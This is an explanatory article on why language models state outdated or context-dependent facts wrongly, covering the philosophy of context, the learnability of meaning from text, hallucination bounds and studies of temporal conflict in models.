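# What text does not record about whether a statement is correct: time, context and source in language models

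## What does a sentence leave out that decides whether it is correct?

Whether a statement is correct often depends on facts it leaves out, such as when and where someone made it, who that person was, how they knew, and whether anyone has since taken it back. Human readers usually supply these facts without noticing. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that omits these facts or only hints at them. As a result, a model may name a former official as the current one, or give a reader in one country the law of another.

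Take the sentence "The president announced a new policy yesterday". Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *JT-Safe-V2*, a technical report on a language model from China Mobile, use it to show what training text lacks: the country, the period and the political background. The list can go on. Someone who has to decide whether to accept the sentence would want to know:

- which president, since universities and chess clubs have presidents too;
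- the day on which the writer wrote it, because "yesterday" picks out a different date every day;
- which policies were already in force, without which nobody can check the word "new";
- whether the writer attended the announcement, read about it, or copied the sentence from another website;
- whether it comes from a news report at all, and not from a novel or a grammar exercise;
- whether the newspaper later corrected the story.

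Other statements depend much less on when and where they are made. The answer to "Why do chameleons change colors?" is the same in Lima and in Oslo, and will be the same next year. That question comes from TruthfulQA, a standard set of 817 questions for testing whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Aula-Blasco and colleagues sorted the set in 2025 and judged 288 questions to be universal and 529, almost two thirds, to depend on time or context. That share is not an estimate for everyday questions, because TruthfulQA consists of questions chosen to trip people up. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) used the same division to score models in English, Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. Every model did substantially better on the universal questions, and some came close to 90% on them, though the two groups may also differ in difficulty for other reasons.

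### From words to truth in two steps

In 1960, the philosopher W. V. Quine sorted sentences by how long a verdict on their truth lasts. People can judge an occasion sentence, such as "His face is dirty", only if they have just looked, and they have to look again on the next occasion. An eternal sentence stays true or false forever, no matter who says it or when. Many sentences fall between these extremes, such as "The crocuses are out", which needs a new verdict about once a year.

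Quine also gave a recipe for turning an ordinary report into an eternal sentence. Replace "now", and the "now" that hides in the tense of the verb, with a date and if necessary a clock reading. Replace a phrase like "the door" with a description that fits only one door. The sentence about the president might become "The president of Chile announced a new housing policy on 12 May 2025". That is either true or false, and it will stay whichever it is. (The word "new" remains a little loose even so.)

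David Kaplan supplied the machinery in *Demonstratives* (1989), which separates two steps that are easy to run together. In step one, the context of use, meaning the speaker, the time and the place, fixes what the speaker has claimed. Kaplan calls this the content. In step two, the content meets a state of the world, the circumstance of evaluation, and comes out true or false. The rule that leads from a context to a content is the character of the expression, and it is what a competent speaker of the language knows. The character of "I", for example, is that it refers to whoever is speaking or writing. For whole sentences the scheme looks like this:

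character: context → content

content: circumstance → true or false

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John and Mary, who both say "I am hungry". The sentence has the same linguistic meaning, or character, both times, but each speaker makes a claim about themselves, so one could be right while the other is wrong.

A reader can make a mistake at either step, and the remedies differ. Suppose Mary leaves a note with those three words on the kitchen table. A visitor who does not know who wrote it does not yet have a claim to check. A second visitor knows that Mary wrote it at noon but wrongly believes that she had just eaten, so he understands the claim but has the wrong facts for checking it. Better information about Mary's lunch would help only the second visitor.

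Kaplan gives a stranger example, "I am here now". Nobody can utter it falsely, but a reader who finds it on a loose sheet of paper can't tell who was where. "David Kaplan is in Portland on 26 March 1977" could easily be false, but any reader can see what to check. Kaplan remarks that sentences whose content is the same in every context, such as "All persons alive in 1977 will have died by 2077", are very useful to people who want to leave historical records. Most writers don't have that aim and write for readers who already know the date.

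There is a technical dispute about whether the date is part of the claim a sentence expresses. *Demonstratives* sets out two readings of "I am writing". The sentence may express a claim about one particular moment, or a claim that specifies no moment and is true at some times and false at others. On either reading, a reader without the date cannot tell whether the sentence is correct.

### Time, situational context, provenance and standing

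Time is the simplest of the four kinds of information that a sentence can leave out. "Obama is president" was correct from January 2009 to January 2017, and that span is its validity period. The example comes from an early survey, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). A term of office has definite start and end dates. "This is the fastest phone on sale" also has a validity period, but only someone who follows the phone market closely could say when it ends.

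Situational context is the place, speaker, listener and circumstances that determine what a sentence or question means. "Keep to the left" is correct for a driver in India but dangerous for one in France. "Which side of the road do I drive on?" is underspecified if no country is named, meaning that it has several correct answers that depend on something unstated. A question can also give some of the necessary information and omit the rest. For example, a TruthfulQA question about what it is illegal to do to a flag in the US names the country but gives no date, and laws change.

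Provenance covers where a claim comes from: its author, outlet, genre and evidence, and whether other sources merely copied it. "This cream clears eczema in a week" is more credible from a dermatologist who has run a trial than from the manufacturer's advertisement, and ten websites repeating the advertisement add no further evidence. *JT-Safe* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2025), the predecessor of the report that discusses the president sentence, similarly argues that an author's affiliation helps a reader judge credibility, and that a claim from a preprint archive calls for more caution than one from a strong journal.

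Provenance does not fit into Kaplan's two steps, because whether the cream works does not depend on who recommends it. Provenance affects how much reason a reader has to believe the claim. Genre is an exception, because it can determine whether a sentence is an error. The 2021 survey gives the example "dragons live behind this mountain range", which a corpus may contain without anyone having meant it as fact. The line would be an error in a hiking guide but not in a novel, because the novelist asserts nothing.

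Standing is whether a text is still endorsed. When a bus company issues a new timetable, the old one in a kitchen drawer looks the same as before. Journals retract papers, courts overrule judgments and parliaments repeal statutes, but old copies continue to circulate unchanged. Standing overlaps with time, but it changes through an act directed at the text itself. When Obama's presidency ended, nobody withdrew the newspapers that had reported it. Losing standing does not always make a text's claims false. "The law forbids this" is usually wrong after the law is repealed, but a retracted paper's conclusion may still be true, even though the paper no longer supports it.

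### How a language model learns and answers

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers run a collection of text through the model and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Feng and colleagues put the collections used to pre-train leading models at 15 to 40 trillion tokens or more.

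Nobody marks the statements in pre-training text as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that models produce confident falsehoods partly because they see only examples of fluent language and have to approximate their overall distribution. The research paper behind that post, which has the same title, adds that the training objective would lead to errors even if the text contained none. For example, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* describes how a model that has learned from "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat", which has the same form even though no one had a reason to write it.

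Missing dates cause a different kind of error, and a little arithmetic makes it visible. Consider the words "The president of the United States is". Which name comes next depends on the date of the document. If the document carries no date, the best possible prediction is an average over all the dates it might have:

P(name | words) = Σ P(date | words) × P(name | words, date), summed over dates

As an invented example, suppose 60% of the documents containing those words come from one president's term and 40% from the successor's. The best prediction for an undated document is then 60% for the former president and 40% for the current one. Every document was correct when it was published, so better fact-checking would not change the prediction. It reflects how much people wrote in each period, which does not show who holds the office now. When the surrounding words contain clues to the date,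 P(date | words) narrows and the prediction improves.

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone, without reading anything when asked. After pre-training, the model only continues text, so it might follow a question with more questions, as a quiz sheet does. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which trains it further on instructions paired with good replies and on judgments, by people or other models, about which of two replies is better. Feng and colleagues credit post-training with correcting some false answers but hold that it also encourages models to answer beyond what they know, with too much confidence. OpenAI partly blames the usual tests, which count correct answers and give nothing for "I don't know", so a model can expect a higher score if it guesses.

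A model's parametric knowledge ends around its knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives cutoffs of August 2023 for Claude Opus 3, July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, so its newest training data were already more than four months old. Haiku 4.5 was still among the company's most recent models on 1 September 2026, over a year after its cutoff.

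A model can get newer information in two ways without any change to its weights. One is the system prompt, text that the developer places before the conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company uses one on its website and in its phone apps to give Claude up-to-date information, such as the current date. The prompts published there do not apply to the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products.

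Anthropic's published *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has a slot for the current date and time, and gives the end of June 2026 as the model's reliable knowledge cutoff. It tells the model to answer as a well-informed person from that month would if talking to someone from today. When asked about current officeholders, the model should give its latest information, warn that this may be out of date, and point to web search. The prompt also corrects a single outdated fact, telling the model to direct people who need help with an eating disorder to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline because NEDA's well-known helpline no longer works.

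In the prompt for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also tells the model that it suspended access to two other Claude models in June 2026 to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. This happened after the training data ended, and Anthropic adds that Claude knows of it "only from this notice". Such notices work for the few facts a developer thinks of in advance.

The other device is web search, in which software sends a query to a search engine and copies text from the results into the material the model reads before it answers. The model can then state things newer than its cutoff, but the retrieved page may be old, undated or a copy of something else.

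### Dropped, implied or never written down

Feng and colleagues describe the usual training collections as "flattened textual data" whose context is often "omitted or implicitly assumed". In their earlier report, *JT-Safe*, they object that developers treat each document as a string of tokens, even though someone wrote it for a purpose, at a particular time and place. Most training documents do reach the model as bare text, because the software that extracts text from web pages discards much of what surrounded it. Facts can be missing in different ways, which determines what anyone can do about them.

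Some of the information was published with the text but left out when the text was collected. A news article has a web address, a byline, a publication date and perhaps a correction notice above the first paragraph. If only the paragraphs are collected, the rest still exists on the publisher's server, and developers can add it back.

Other information is implied. "The prime minister, Tony Blair, will open the bridge on Thursday" gives no year, but it must date from between 1997 and 2007, and anyone who knows when the bridge opened can work out the week. Prices, product names and spelling are also clues to dates and places. A reader can infer the missing information from these clues, as a historian does with an undated letter.

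Some of the missing information was never written down. A note on a shop door that reads "Back in ten minutes" doesn't show when it was posted, and neither does a photograph of it. When a user types "Can I park here?", the model can't find out which street the user is on from any collection of text, however large. It has to ask, or a device has to report the location.

A single forum post can lack information in all these ways. The forum's software stored the time of the post, the phone the writer complains about narrows down the year, and perhaps only two friends ever knew whether the writer was joking.

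*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* treats these cases alike. It observes that "I like you", "the sun is shining" and "Obama is president" can each be correct or not, depending on place, time and speaker. It concludes that "such context is not captured in the training data" and that a model therefore cannot learn it. This is true of the note on the shop door, but it is too strong as a general claim. Obama's presidency is a counterexample, because many texts mention when it began and ended.

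Later measurements support this. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) tested 18 models on dated statements of fact, some dated within the period when the fact was true and some outside it. The five best models preferred the correctly dated statement 72% to 83% of the time. Even small models, with fewer than 500 million weights, did better than chance, and the largest model in the study, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, did best. Models therefore learn from text when facts are true, though even the best one preferred the wrong date in about one comparison in six. Every statement in the test included a date, so the test did not measure the harder task of working out a date that is not stated.

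## How much of the missing information can be inferred from text?

The calculation about the undated president works for any missing fact. Let c stand for whatever context the training text leaves out, such as the year, the country or the kind of source. The average over dates then becomes an average over contexts:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | question, c) × P(c | question), summed over c

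P(answer | question, c) is how often writers in context c give that answer, and P(c | question) is the share of the relevant documents that come from that context. The formula does not include who will later ask the question or when.

Suppose that 100 documents name the holder of some office. Eighty date from the old holder's term and 20 from the new one's, and all of them were correct on the day they appeared. In pre-training, a model pays a penalty for every word, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that word. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A model that gives the old holder 80% and the new one 20% pays on average

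−0.8 × log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits

No other split does better. A model with the percentages reversed would be more useful today, but it would pay 1.92 bits on these documents, so training would push it back towards 80/20. If every document carried its date, a model could predict the name with certainty and pay nothing, which makes the date worth 0.72 bits. (In use, the 80/20 split can turn into 100/0, because software that always picks the most probable word will name the old holder every time.)

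An undated document may still contain a clue to its date. Suppose 8 of the 80 older documents and 12 of the 20 newer ones mention a certain electric car. The new holder then leads by 12 to 8 among documents that mention the car, and the old holder leads by 72 to 8 among the rest. Knowing whether a document mentions the car lowers the average penalty from 0.72 to 0.57 bits, which is about a fifth of the reduction that knowing the date would give. A large model can combine many such clues.

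The same arithmetic applies to place and source. If 70 documents about driving come from countries that drive on the right and 30 from countries that drive on the left, the best prediction without knowing the country is 70/30, and knowing the country provides 0.88 bits. If 90 pages about an eczema cream come from sellers who praise it and 10 from doctors who found no effect, knowing the kind of source provides 0.47 bits. A model that infers the country has the right answer for that country, but a model that infers that a seller wrote the page can predict only what the page will claim, and still has to learn from somewhere else whether the claim is correct.

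### Two worlds with the same text

Clues run out when the missing fact leaves no trace. Imagine two worlds, A and B, that differ in some fact, and suppose that people in both write exactly the same texts with exactly the same frequencies. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | text) / P(B | text) = P(A) / P(B) × P(text | A) / P(text | B)

The last fraction equals 1 whatever the text is, so reading the text doesn't change the odds. A larger corpus doesn't help, because each additional document also multiplies the odds by 1. The note on the shop door is an example, because the shopkeeper would have used the same words on Monday as on Tuesday.

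Exact equality is a strict condition, however. If a phrase appears in 10% of documents in one world and 10.1% in the other, a learner can tell the worlds apart, but only with several hundred thousand documents. Much of the dispute about what models can learn from text is about whether such differences exist and whether any actual corpus is large enough to reveal them.

### The octopus and the replies to it

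*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) gives the best-known argument that text alone is not enough to learn meaning. It defines meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the purposes for which people use expressions. Those intents concern things outside language, and training text contains only the expressions.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that is good at finding statistical patterns taps the cable. It has never seen either island and knows no English, but it learns to predict B's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk well. But when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only reply "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say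 on similar occasions. When a bear attacks A and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help. Bender and Koller argue that more eavesdropping would not have helped, because people constantly have new things to communicate.

*To Dissect an Octopus* (Michael, 2020) reviews the replies to Bender and Koller's octopus story. Critics said that the octopus only has to produce text, so it could in principle learn the exact function that leads from A's messages to B's answers. They also said that GPT-2's failure on Bender and Koller's simple arithmetic problems proved little, because its developers had trained it to continue web pages, which is a different task from giving correct answers. Bender and Koller had suggested that such arithmetic was beyond any pure language model, but the blogger Gwern Branwen soon got right answers to their problems from GPT-2's successor,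 GPT-3. Michael also points out that the thesis is weak, since it predicts only that some test will eventually expose the octopus, but still finds the story valuable because it draws attention to the context that B has and the octopus lacks.

The story does not distinguish between two kinds of context that the octopus lacks. The octopus does not know what a coconut is, and it does not know what is happening on A's island this afternoon. Plenty of text about coconuts might partly teach it what a coconut is, but it can find out what is happening on the island only from a message sent from there.

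### Expressions that change their value

One objection concerns the small checks that programmers often write into their code, for instance that x equals 3 after the line "x = 3". Such checks connect expressions to their values, and Bender and Koller grant that a learner equipped to interpret them might get at the meaning of a programming language. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) prove a theorem about how much a perfect learner could learn from such checks, which they call assertions. Their learner can ask an oracle only whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, but it can ask as often as it likes. The oracle is a generous substitute for a corpus in which people mostly assert true things. The learner succeeds if it can represent every expression in a way that lets a program determine whether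 any two expressions are equal in any context.

The learner can succeed if the language is strongly transparent, meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it is valid. For example, "2 + 6" is 8 in every sum. The learner lists all possible strings in a fixed order and queries the oracle about each in turn until it finds one that equals the target expression. It then represents the expression by that string's position on the list. Expressions with the same value stop at the same string, so they get the same number. The search always ends because the expression itself is on the list.

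The method fails without transparency. In the counterexample, a short program tests whether a number n is smaller than M, but the program doesn't contain the value of M. M is different in each language of the family, and in one language it is infinite, so the test is always true. Suppose the learner has tried many values of n, up to 1,000, and the test was true each time. M could be infinite, or it could be 1,001. The two languages give the same answers until n = 1,001, where the learner must be wrong about one of them. More tests don't help, because a larger finite M would fit those results too. This is the identical-text argument applied to a finite amount of text.

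The proof depends on n having no upper limit. If n can't exceed a million, the learner can find M with about 20 questions by halving the range each time. The proof also requires the learner to make no mistakes, and it assumes that the value of an expression can depend on the surrounding words but not on anything outside the text. In English, the value of "that" or "the dog" can also depend on what the speaker is pointing at. Merrill and colleagues expect this to make learning even harder, but they don't prove anything about natural languages.

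Experiments with trained models support the same conclusion. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) describes models of the GPT-2 and RoBERTa type trained only on expressions in a small logical language. The models could consistently evaluate and compare expressions when the language was transparent. They did substantially worse when it was not transparent but everything else was the same.

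In an appendix, Merrill and colleagues consider a corpus by many authors with different beliefs, which is closer to the web. An equation enters this corpus if at least one author accepts it. In an invented example, Anna thinks that a shop sells neither bread nor milk. She accepts that "it sells bread" and "it sells milk" have the same truth value, so the equation enters the corpus. Ben may agree with her, or he may think that the shop sells only milk, but the equation is in the corpus either way. Merrill and colleagues show that even infinitely many assertions in such a corpus can leave it open whether two expressions are equivalent. If the assertions carried their authors' names, the text would show whether Ben accepted the equation, so the learner fails here because the corpus doesn't record who said what.

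### What cooperative writers give away

Stronger assumptions about writers lead to a more hopeful result. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) start from the averaging formula but replace c with the speaker's beliefs about the world. The text "We swung our swords. That was ever so long ago." could come from a Viking hero or, less probably, from someone reviewing a coffee maker on Reddit. Its frequency in a corpus adds up over all such speakers, and the model never observes which one produced it. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen ask what could be extracted from a model that had learned all these frequencies perfectly.

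If speakers picked at random among the sentences they believe, the frequencies of sentence pairs would reveal entailment, the relation in which one sentence cannot be true without the other. Anyone who said "John has two cats" would also believe "John has a cat", and would be just as likely to say that next as to repeat "John has two cats". Only some of these speakers would believe "John has a dog", so that continuation would be rarer. Sentence x entails sentence y exactly when "x, then y" would be as frequent as "x, then x".

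Real people rarely repeat themselves or spell out what they have just implied. The paper's main theorem is about cooperative speakers, known as Gricean after the philosopher Paul Grice, who try to be both informative and brief. For them, x entails y exactly when

P(x, then y) / P(x, then stop) = P(y, then y) / P(y, then stop)

The right-hand side measures how readily people repeat y when they have just said it, so that repeating it gives the listener no new information. If they are equally reluctant to say y after x, then y is redundant there too.

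A model would need a great deal of text to use this test. Merrill and colleagues estimate that counting frequencies would take about 10¹⁰ sentences to test entailment between four-word sentences, roughly the amount GPT-3 trained on. Ten-word sentences would take 10¹⁷, or ten million times as much. A model can generalize beyond what it has counted, and simple models trained on up to ten million artificial texts did separate entailed pairs from the rest better than chance. But the test requires the probability of someone saying the same sentence twice in a row. That hardly ever happens in real text, so ordinary training does little to improve a model's estimate of it. People who do repeat themselves often want to make sure they were understood, which the theory doesn't account for.

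Merrill and colleagues also prove a more general result, the converse of the identical-text argument. Any relation of meaning can be recovered from frequencies if, for every two candidate meanings, some text has a different probability under each. The proof gives no method for recovering it.

All this concerns relations between sentences. The theorem assumes only that speakers believe what they say, so their statements may be false or out of date. A perfect model could learn from documents written in 2010 that "Obama is president" entails "Obama holds public office" without learning whether either sentence is still correct.

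### Facts that appear only once

A finite corpus brings errors of another kind, which would occur even if every statement carried its full context. Adam Kalai and three co-authors, in OpenAI's research paper on hallucination, derive them from a sorting task. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training data and half random errors. A language model can sort the pile if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The rate of errors in the text that the model generates then obeys

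error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the pile sorted wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, since everyone has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of real text those statements make up. Pre-training tends to keep this gap small. A calibrated model that sorts 10% of the pile wrongly will therefore make errors in almost 20% or more of what it generates.

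Correct birthdays are hard to tell from incorrect ones because they follow no pattern, so a model can't infer a date it hasn't read. Kalai and his co-authors use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many dates a model has missed. If many items in a sample appear exactly once, many others are probably missing from it. When 20% of the birthday facts in a corpus appear only once, a model that has only been pre-trained should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of this result, which left out prompts and the answer "I don't know", in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

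A program can avoid such errors by looking up answers to a fixed list of questions and replying "I don't know" to everything else, but it is then no longer a calibrated model of how people write. Much worse cases are possible in theory. According to *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026), there are collections of formal languages for which an adversary can prevent any learning algorithm from ever producing a correct string. Nobody selects web text to defeat a learner in this way, so this worst-case result cannot be used to predict how chatbots behave.

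The birthday bound doesn't cover errors that come from missing context. It assumes that every training statement is valid and that an answer can be judged from the question and answer alone. OpenAI's paper gives the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones, but it leaves such cases for future work. The bound's example is also a fact that never changes, a person's birthday. The name of a small town's mayor is harder to infer, because few documents name the mayor and some of those were written during the previous mayor's term.

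### Signs of truth in the text

The theorems so far do little to settle whether ordinary text contains signs of truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that it does. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis holds that false statements tend to appear near other false statements, and true ones near true ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax may well add that the Earth is flat. A model that recognizes the hoax claim as false can then better predict the flat-Earth claim, so training on next-word prediction rewards it for tracking truth.

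Their evidence from real text is weak. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, annotators labelled events by whether the article presents them as having happened. About 2% of the firmly labelled events were "certain-false", and two events from the same article were both certain-false about twice as often as chance would predict. But "certain-false" means that the article denies the event happened, so a sentence containing such an event, like "The bridge did not collapse", can be true. Nobody checked the articles against the facts.

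The experiments are more convincing about what a model would do if the hypothesis were correct. Ravfogel and colleagues invented a world of 512 subjects, each with one correct attribute, and trained a small network on pairs of statements. In 99% of the pairs both statements were correct, and in the rest the attributes were random. By the averaging formula, knowing the kind of pair provides at most 0.08 bits, far less than knowing the date in the office-holder example. The network still learned to distinguish the two kinds. It memorized the correct attributes within about 1,000 training batches. After about 7,500 batches, its internal activations abruptly began to separate true pairs from false ones, and at about the same time it became less confident in the memorized attribute whenever the preceding statement was false. The separation did not appear when all the pairs were correct.

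*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* also tested Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with ordinary training, on facts about which languages people speak. After two false sentences, the probability of the correct answer was 4.55 times lower than after two true ones. A simple classifier could use the model's activations to tell true sentences from false ones with more than 95% accuracy. Shifting the activations in the "true" direction tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences.

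An older explanation is that models learn to imitate personas, or types of writer, some truthful and some not. Joshi and colleagues argued in 2024, as Ravfogel and colleagues summarize it, that models recognize these personas by their style, such as the formal tone of Wikipedia or the casual tone of social media. The invented world had no such stylistic cues, so a model can also learn to track truth without them, though it takes longer. The two explanations are compatible, and in both a model infers something about a text's source from the text itself. False statements written in the style of an encyclopedia will mislead a model that relies on style alone.

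In their experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues treat the attribute that is frequent in the training data for a given subject as the true one, which is a problem for outdated statements. By that standard, the old office-holder with 80 documents counts as true, and the 20 correct documents about the successor look like errors. A signal based on frequency helps against flat-Earth claims, which most text contradicts, but it favors the outdated version of any fact that has changed recently.

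### What people don't bother to write

Frequencies also mislead because people rarely write down the obvious, which researchers call reporting bias. Michael's examples in *To Dissect an Octopus* include black sheep and blue bananas, which get mentioned because they are unusual, and the phrase "pigs fly", which may well be more common than "pigs walk". This bias distorts P(answer | question, c) itself in the averaging formula, so a model could know the year, country and author of every document and still overestimate how common unusual things are.

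Michael thinks a model could conceivably reverse-engineer the bias and learn which facts people leave out. The theorem about cooperative speakers makes this more plausible, since it also relies on people skipping what their listeners already know, so that what they leave out carries information. The same habit explains why a local reporter doesn't name the country.

### Which gaps a model can fill

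Time is the easiest of the four kinds of missing information to infer, because texts contain many dates and clues to dates, such as verb tense. However, no training document can record when a user will ask a question after the model's release.

Some of a text's provenance can be inferred from its wording. Style indicates the genre and the type of writer, and long passages of identical wording reveal copying. It is much harder to tell whether a witness saw the accident they describe, or whether ten articles in different words all go back to one press release. Where an honest and a dishonest author would have written the same sentence, the identical-text argument applies in full, because the sentence alone cannot show which of them wrote it.

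Some situational context, such as a document's place of origin, is often easy to guess. The situation of the person asking a question is harder to infer, because a short question such as "Is this legal?" contains almost no clues. Without those clues, the averaging formula favors answers from the countries that produced the most text.

Standing is the hardest to infer from the text, because old copies are not updated. It is recorded only in other documents, such as a retraction notice or a later judgment. A model must have read one of these, connected it with the right text, and given it more weight than all the earlier documents that cite the original with approval.

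## Why do models give outdated answers to questions they can answer correctly?

When a model names a company's former chief executive as the current one, its training data may not have included anything about the successor. Or the data may have covered both, and the model gives the older name a higher probability when the question carries no date. Adding a year to the question may be enough to fix the second problem, but the first requires new information, from further training or from a web page.

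### Changes the model never read about

Facts that changed after a model's knowledge cutoff show the effect of the first cause on its own. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 such facts in *Retrieved but Not Read*, including football transfers and PayPal's change of chief executive in March 2026. Without web search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered 24 of 103 open questions about such facts (23%). Its training data ended before the changes, so this score roughly measures how often a model can infer or guess a change it has not read about.

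Most tests of leading models mix the two causes. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, combined questions about fast-changing facts from three existing test sets. Without search, GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 34.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 26.4%. The scores are low partly because the creators of one set had refined its questions until leading models failed. GPT-5.4 scored 69.4% on the easiest set.

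Some of the spread between models probably reflects the age of their training data. *Re-Search* (2026) lists stated cutoffs of August 2025 for GPT-5.4 and January 2025 for Google's Gemma-4-31B, which scored 15.3%, but the two models also differ in many other ways. Hu and colleagues did not check whether rewording a question would have produced the right answer, so we can't tell from their scores how many of the errors concerned facts the model had learned.

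### When the model has read both versions

Programmers run into the second cause when a software library replaces one command with another. The machine learning library PyTorch now recommends `torch.linalg.svd` in place of `torch.svd`, but a lot of code on the web uses the old command. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) collected prompts for which a model wrote the outdated command in all three of its completions. The averaging formula predicts this, since code written before the change still counts towards the average.

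Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, measured how often a newer fact loses in this way. They call the failure parametric temporal conflict, and it has two conditions:

P(older answer | question) > P(newer answer | question)

P(newer answer | question, date) ≫ P(older answer | question, date)

So the older answer wins when the question has no date, and the newer one wins clearly when it has one. (In the actual counts, any lead was enough.)

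The test material consists of 8,746 changes of office between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The offices are head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson and head coach. Software kept only changes in which the earlier holder had served at least 180 days and the successor took over within 60 days of the end of that term. Hossain and colleagues drew a sample of 200 records for people to check, but report no results from that check.

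For each change there is a plain question, such as "Who is the head of state of France?", and a dated one, such as "As of 2013, who was the head of state of France?" The researchers compute the probability the model assigns to each of the two names, rather than having it write an answer, and average over tokens so that long names are not at a disadvantage. They tested Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 in two sizes (1.5 and 7 billion weights), Mistral-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. All four are base models, which have had pre-training but no post-training.

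A filter then removes the facts a model seems never to have learned. A record stays in only if the newer name gets an average log-probability of at least −3 per token after the dated question, which corresponds to about 5% per token. This is a lenient test. Suppose that a name has three tokens, and that the model gives the first a probability of only 1 in 2,000. Once the first token is there, the rest of the name is easy to guess, so the other two get 50% and 90%. With natural logarithms, the average is

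(−7.6 − 0.7 − 0.1) / 3 = −2.8

and the name passes. Some of the "recoverable" facts may therefore be names that the model merely finds plausible.

### What each percentage counts

The percentages in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* have different denominators, and they are easy to misread without them.

| Measure | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older name ahead on the plain question, of all 8,746 records | 53.0% | 54.4% | 54.0% | 54.0% |
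| Records that pass the filter, of all 8,746 | 28.2% | 39.8% | 64.6% | 66.1% |
| Confirmed conflicts | 101 | 248 | 481 | 596 |
| Confirmed conflicts, of records that pass the filter | 4.1% | 7.1% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Date prefix puts the newer name ahead, of confirmed conflicts | 61% | 78% | 79% | 81% |
| Patched activations put the newer name ahead, of confirmed conflicts | 72% | 85% | 82% | 82% |

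The first row is close to the 50% expected by chance, so it is not evidence of a strong bias towards old facts. This may be partly because the "newer" name is often out of date too. Each change of office in a country or club has its own record, and one record pairs Nicolas Sarkozy with François Hollande, who replaced him as president of France in 2012. For a model trained in the 2020s, the right answer to the plain question is Emmanuel Macron. Whether such a model ranks Sarkozy or Hollande second is weak evidence of how up to date it is.

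Llama ranks the older name above the newer one in about 4,720 records, of which 596, or about one in eight, are confirmed conflicts. For the smallest Qwen model, the share is about one in 46. In the other cases, the newer name failed the filter or the older name stayed ahead even with a date. The model may still have learned the newer fact in these cases, since a different wording might have produced it, but there is no evidence that it did.

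The published totals also imply that, across all the records, the dated question switched Llama's answer from the older name to the newer one in 7.3% of cases and the other way in 2.8%. For the smallest Qwen model, the figures are 2.4% and 1.9%. Because these two rates are so close, much of what looks like recovered knowledge in that model could come from cases where both names were almost equally likely and any change of wording would switch the answer.

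The 61% to 81% in the table are the success rates for a second way of giving the date, a short prefix such as "In 2013:" before the plain question. Hossain and colleagues selected the conflicts by how models responded to "As of 2013", so that wording would succeed every time by definition. The prefix gives the same date but fails in 19% to 39% of cases. An instruction to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact was much less effective, succeeding in 15% to 42% of cases. In a control group of records without a conflict, the prefix did little harm, leaving 93% to 98% of answers unchanged.

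Conflicts were most common for heads of state, reaching 23.5% of those records in Llama. In the three larger models, they peaked for changes in 2020 and 2021. Text about the successors from those years had little time to accumulate before the training data ended. This fits the averaging formula, although Hossain and colleagues did not count documents.

### Where the older answer wins inside the model

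A language model processes text in layers, each of which updates a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Hossain and colleagues used activation patching to find out where a date has its effect. They ran a model on the dated question, copied the last token's activations at one layer, and pasted them into a run on the plain question. Patching at the most effective layer put the newer name ahead in 72% to 85% of the confirmed conflicts.

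Patching had almost no effect in roughly the first 60% of the layers and a large effect after that. In both Qwen models, the effect was near its peak from layer 22 to layer 27 of 28. Llama's peak is less informative because it is in the last layer. The activations there directly determine the next token, so pasting them in amounts to pasting in the start of the answer.

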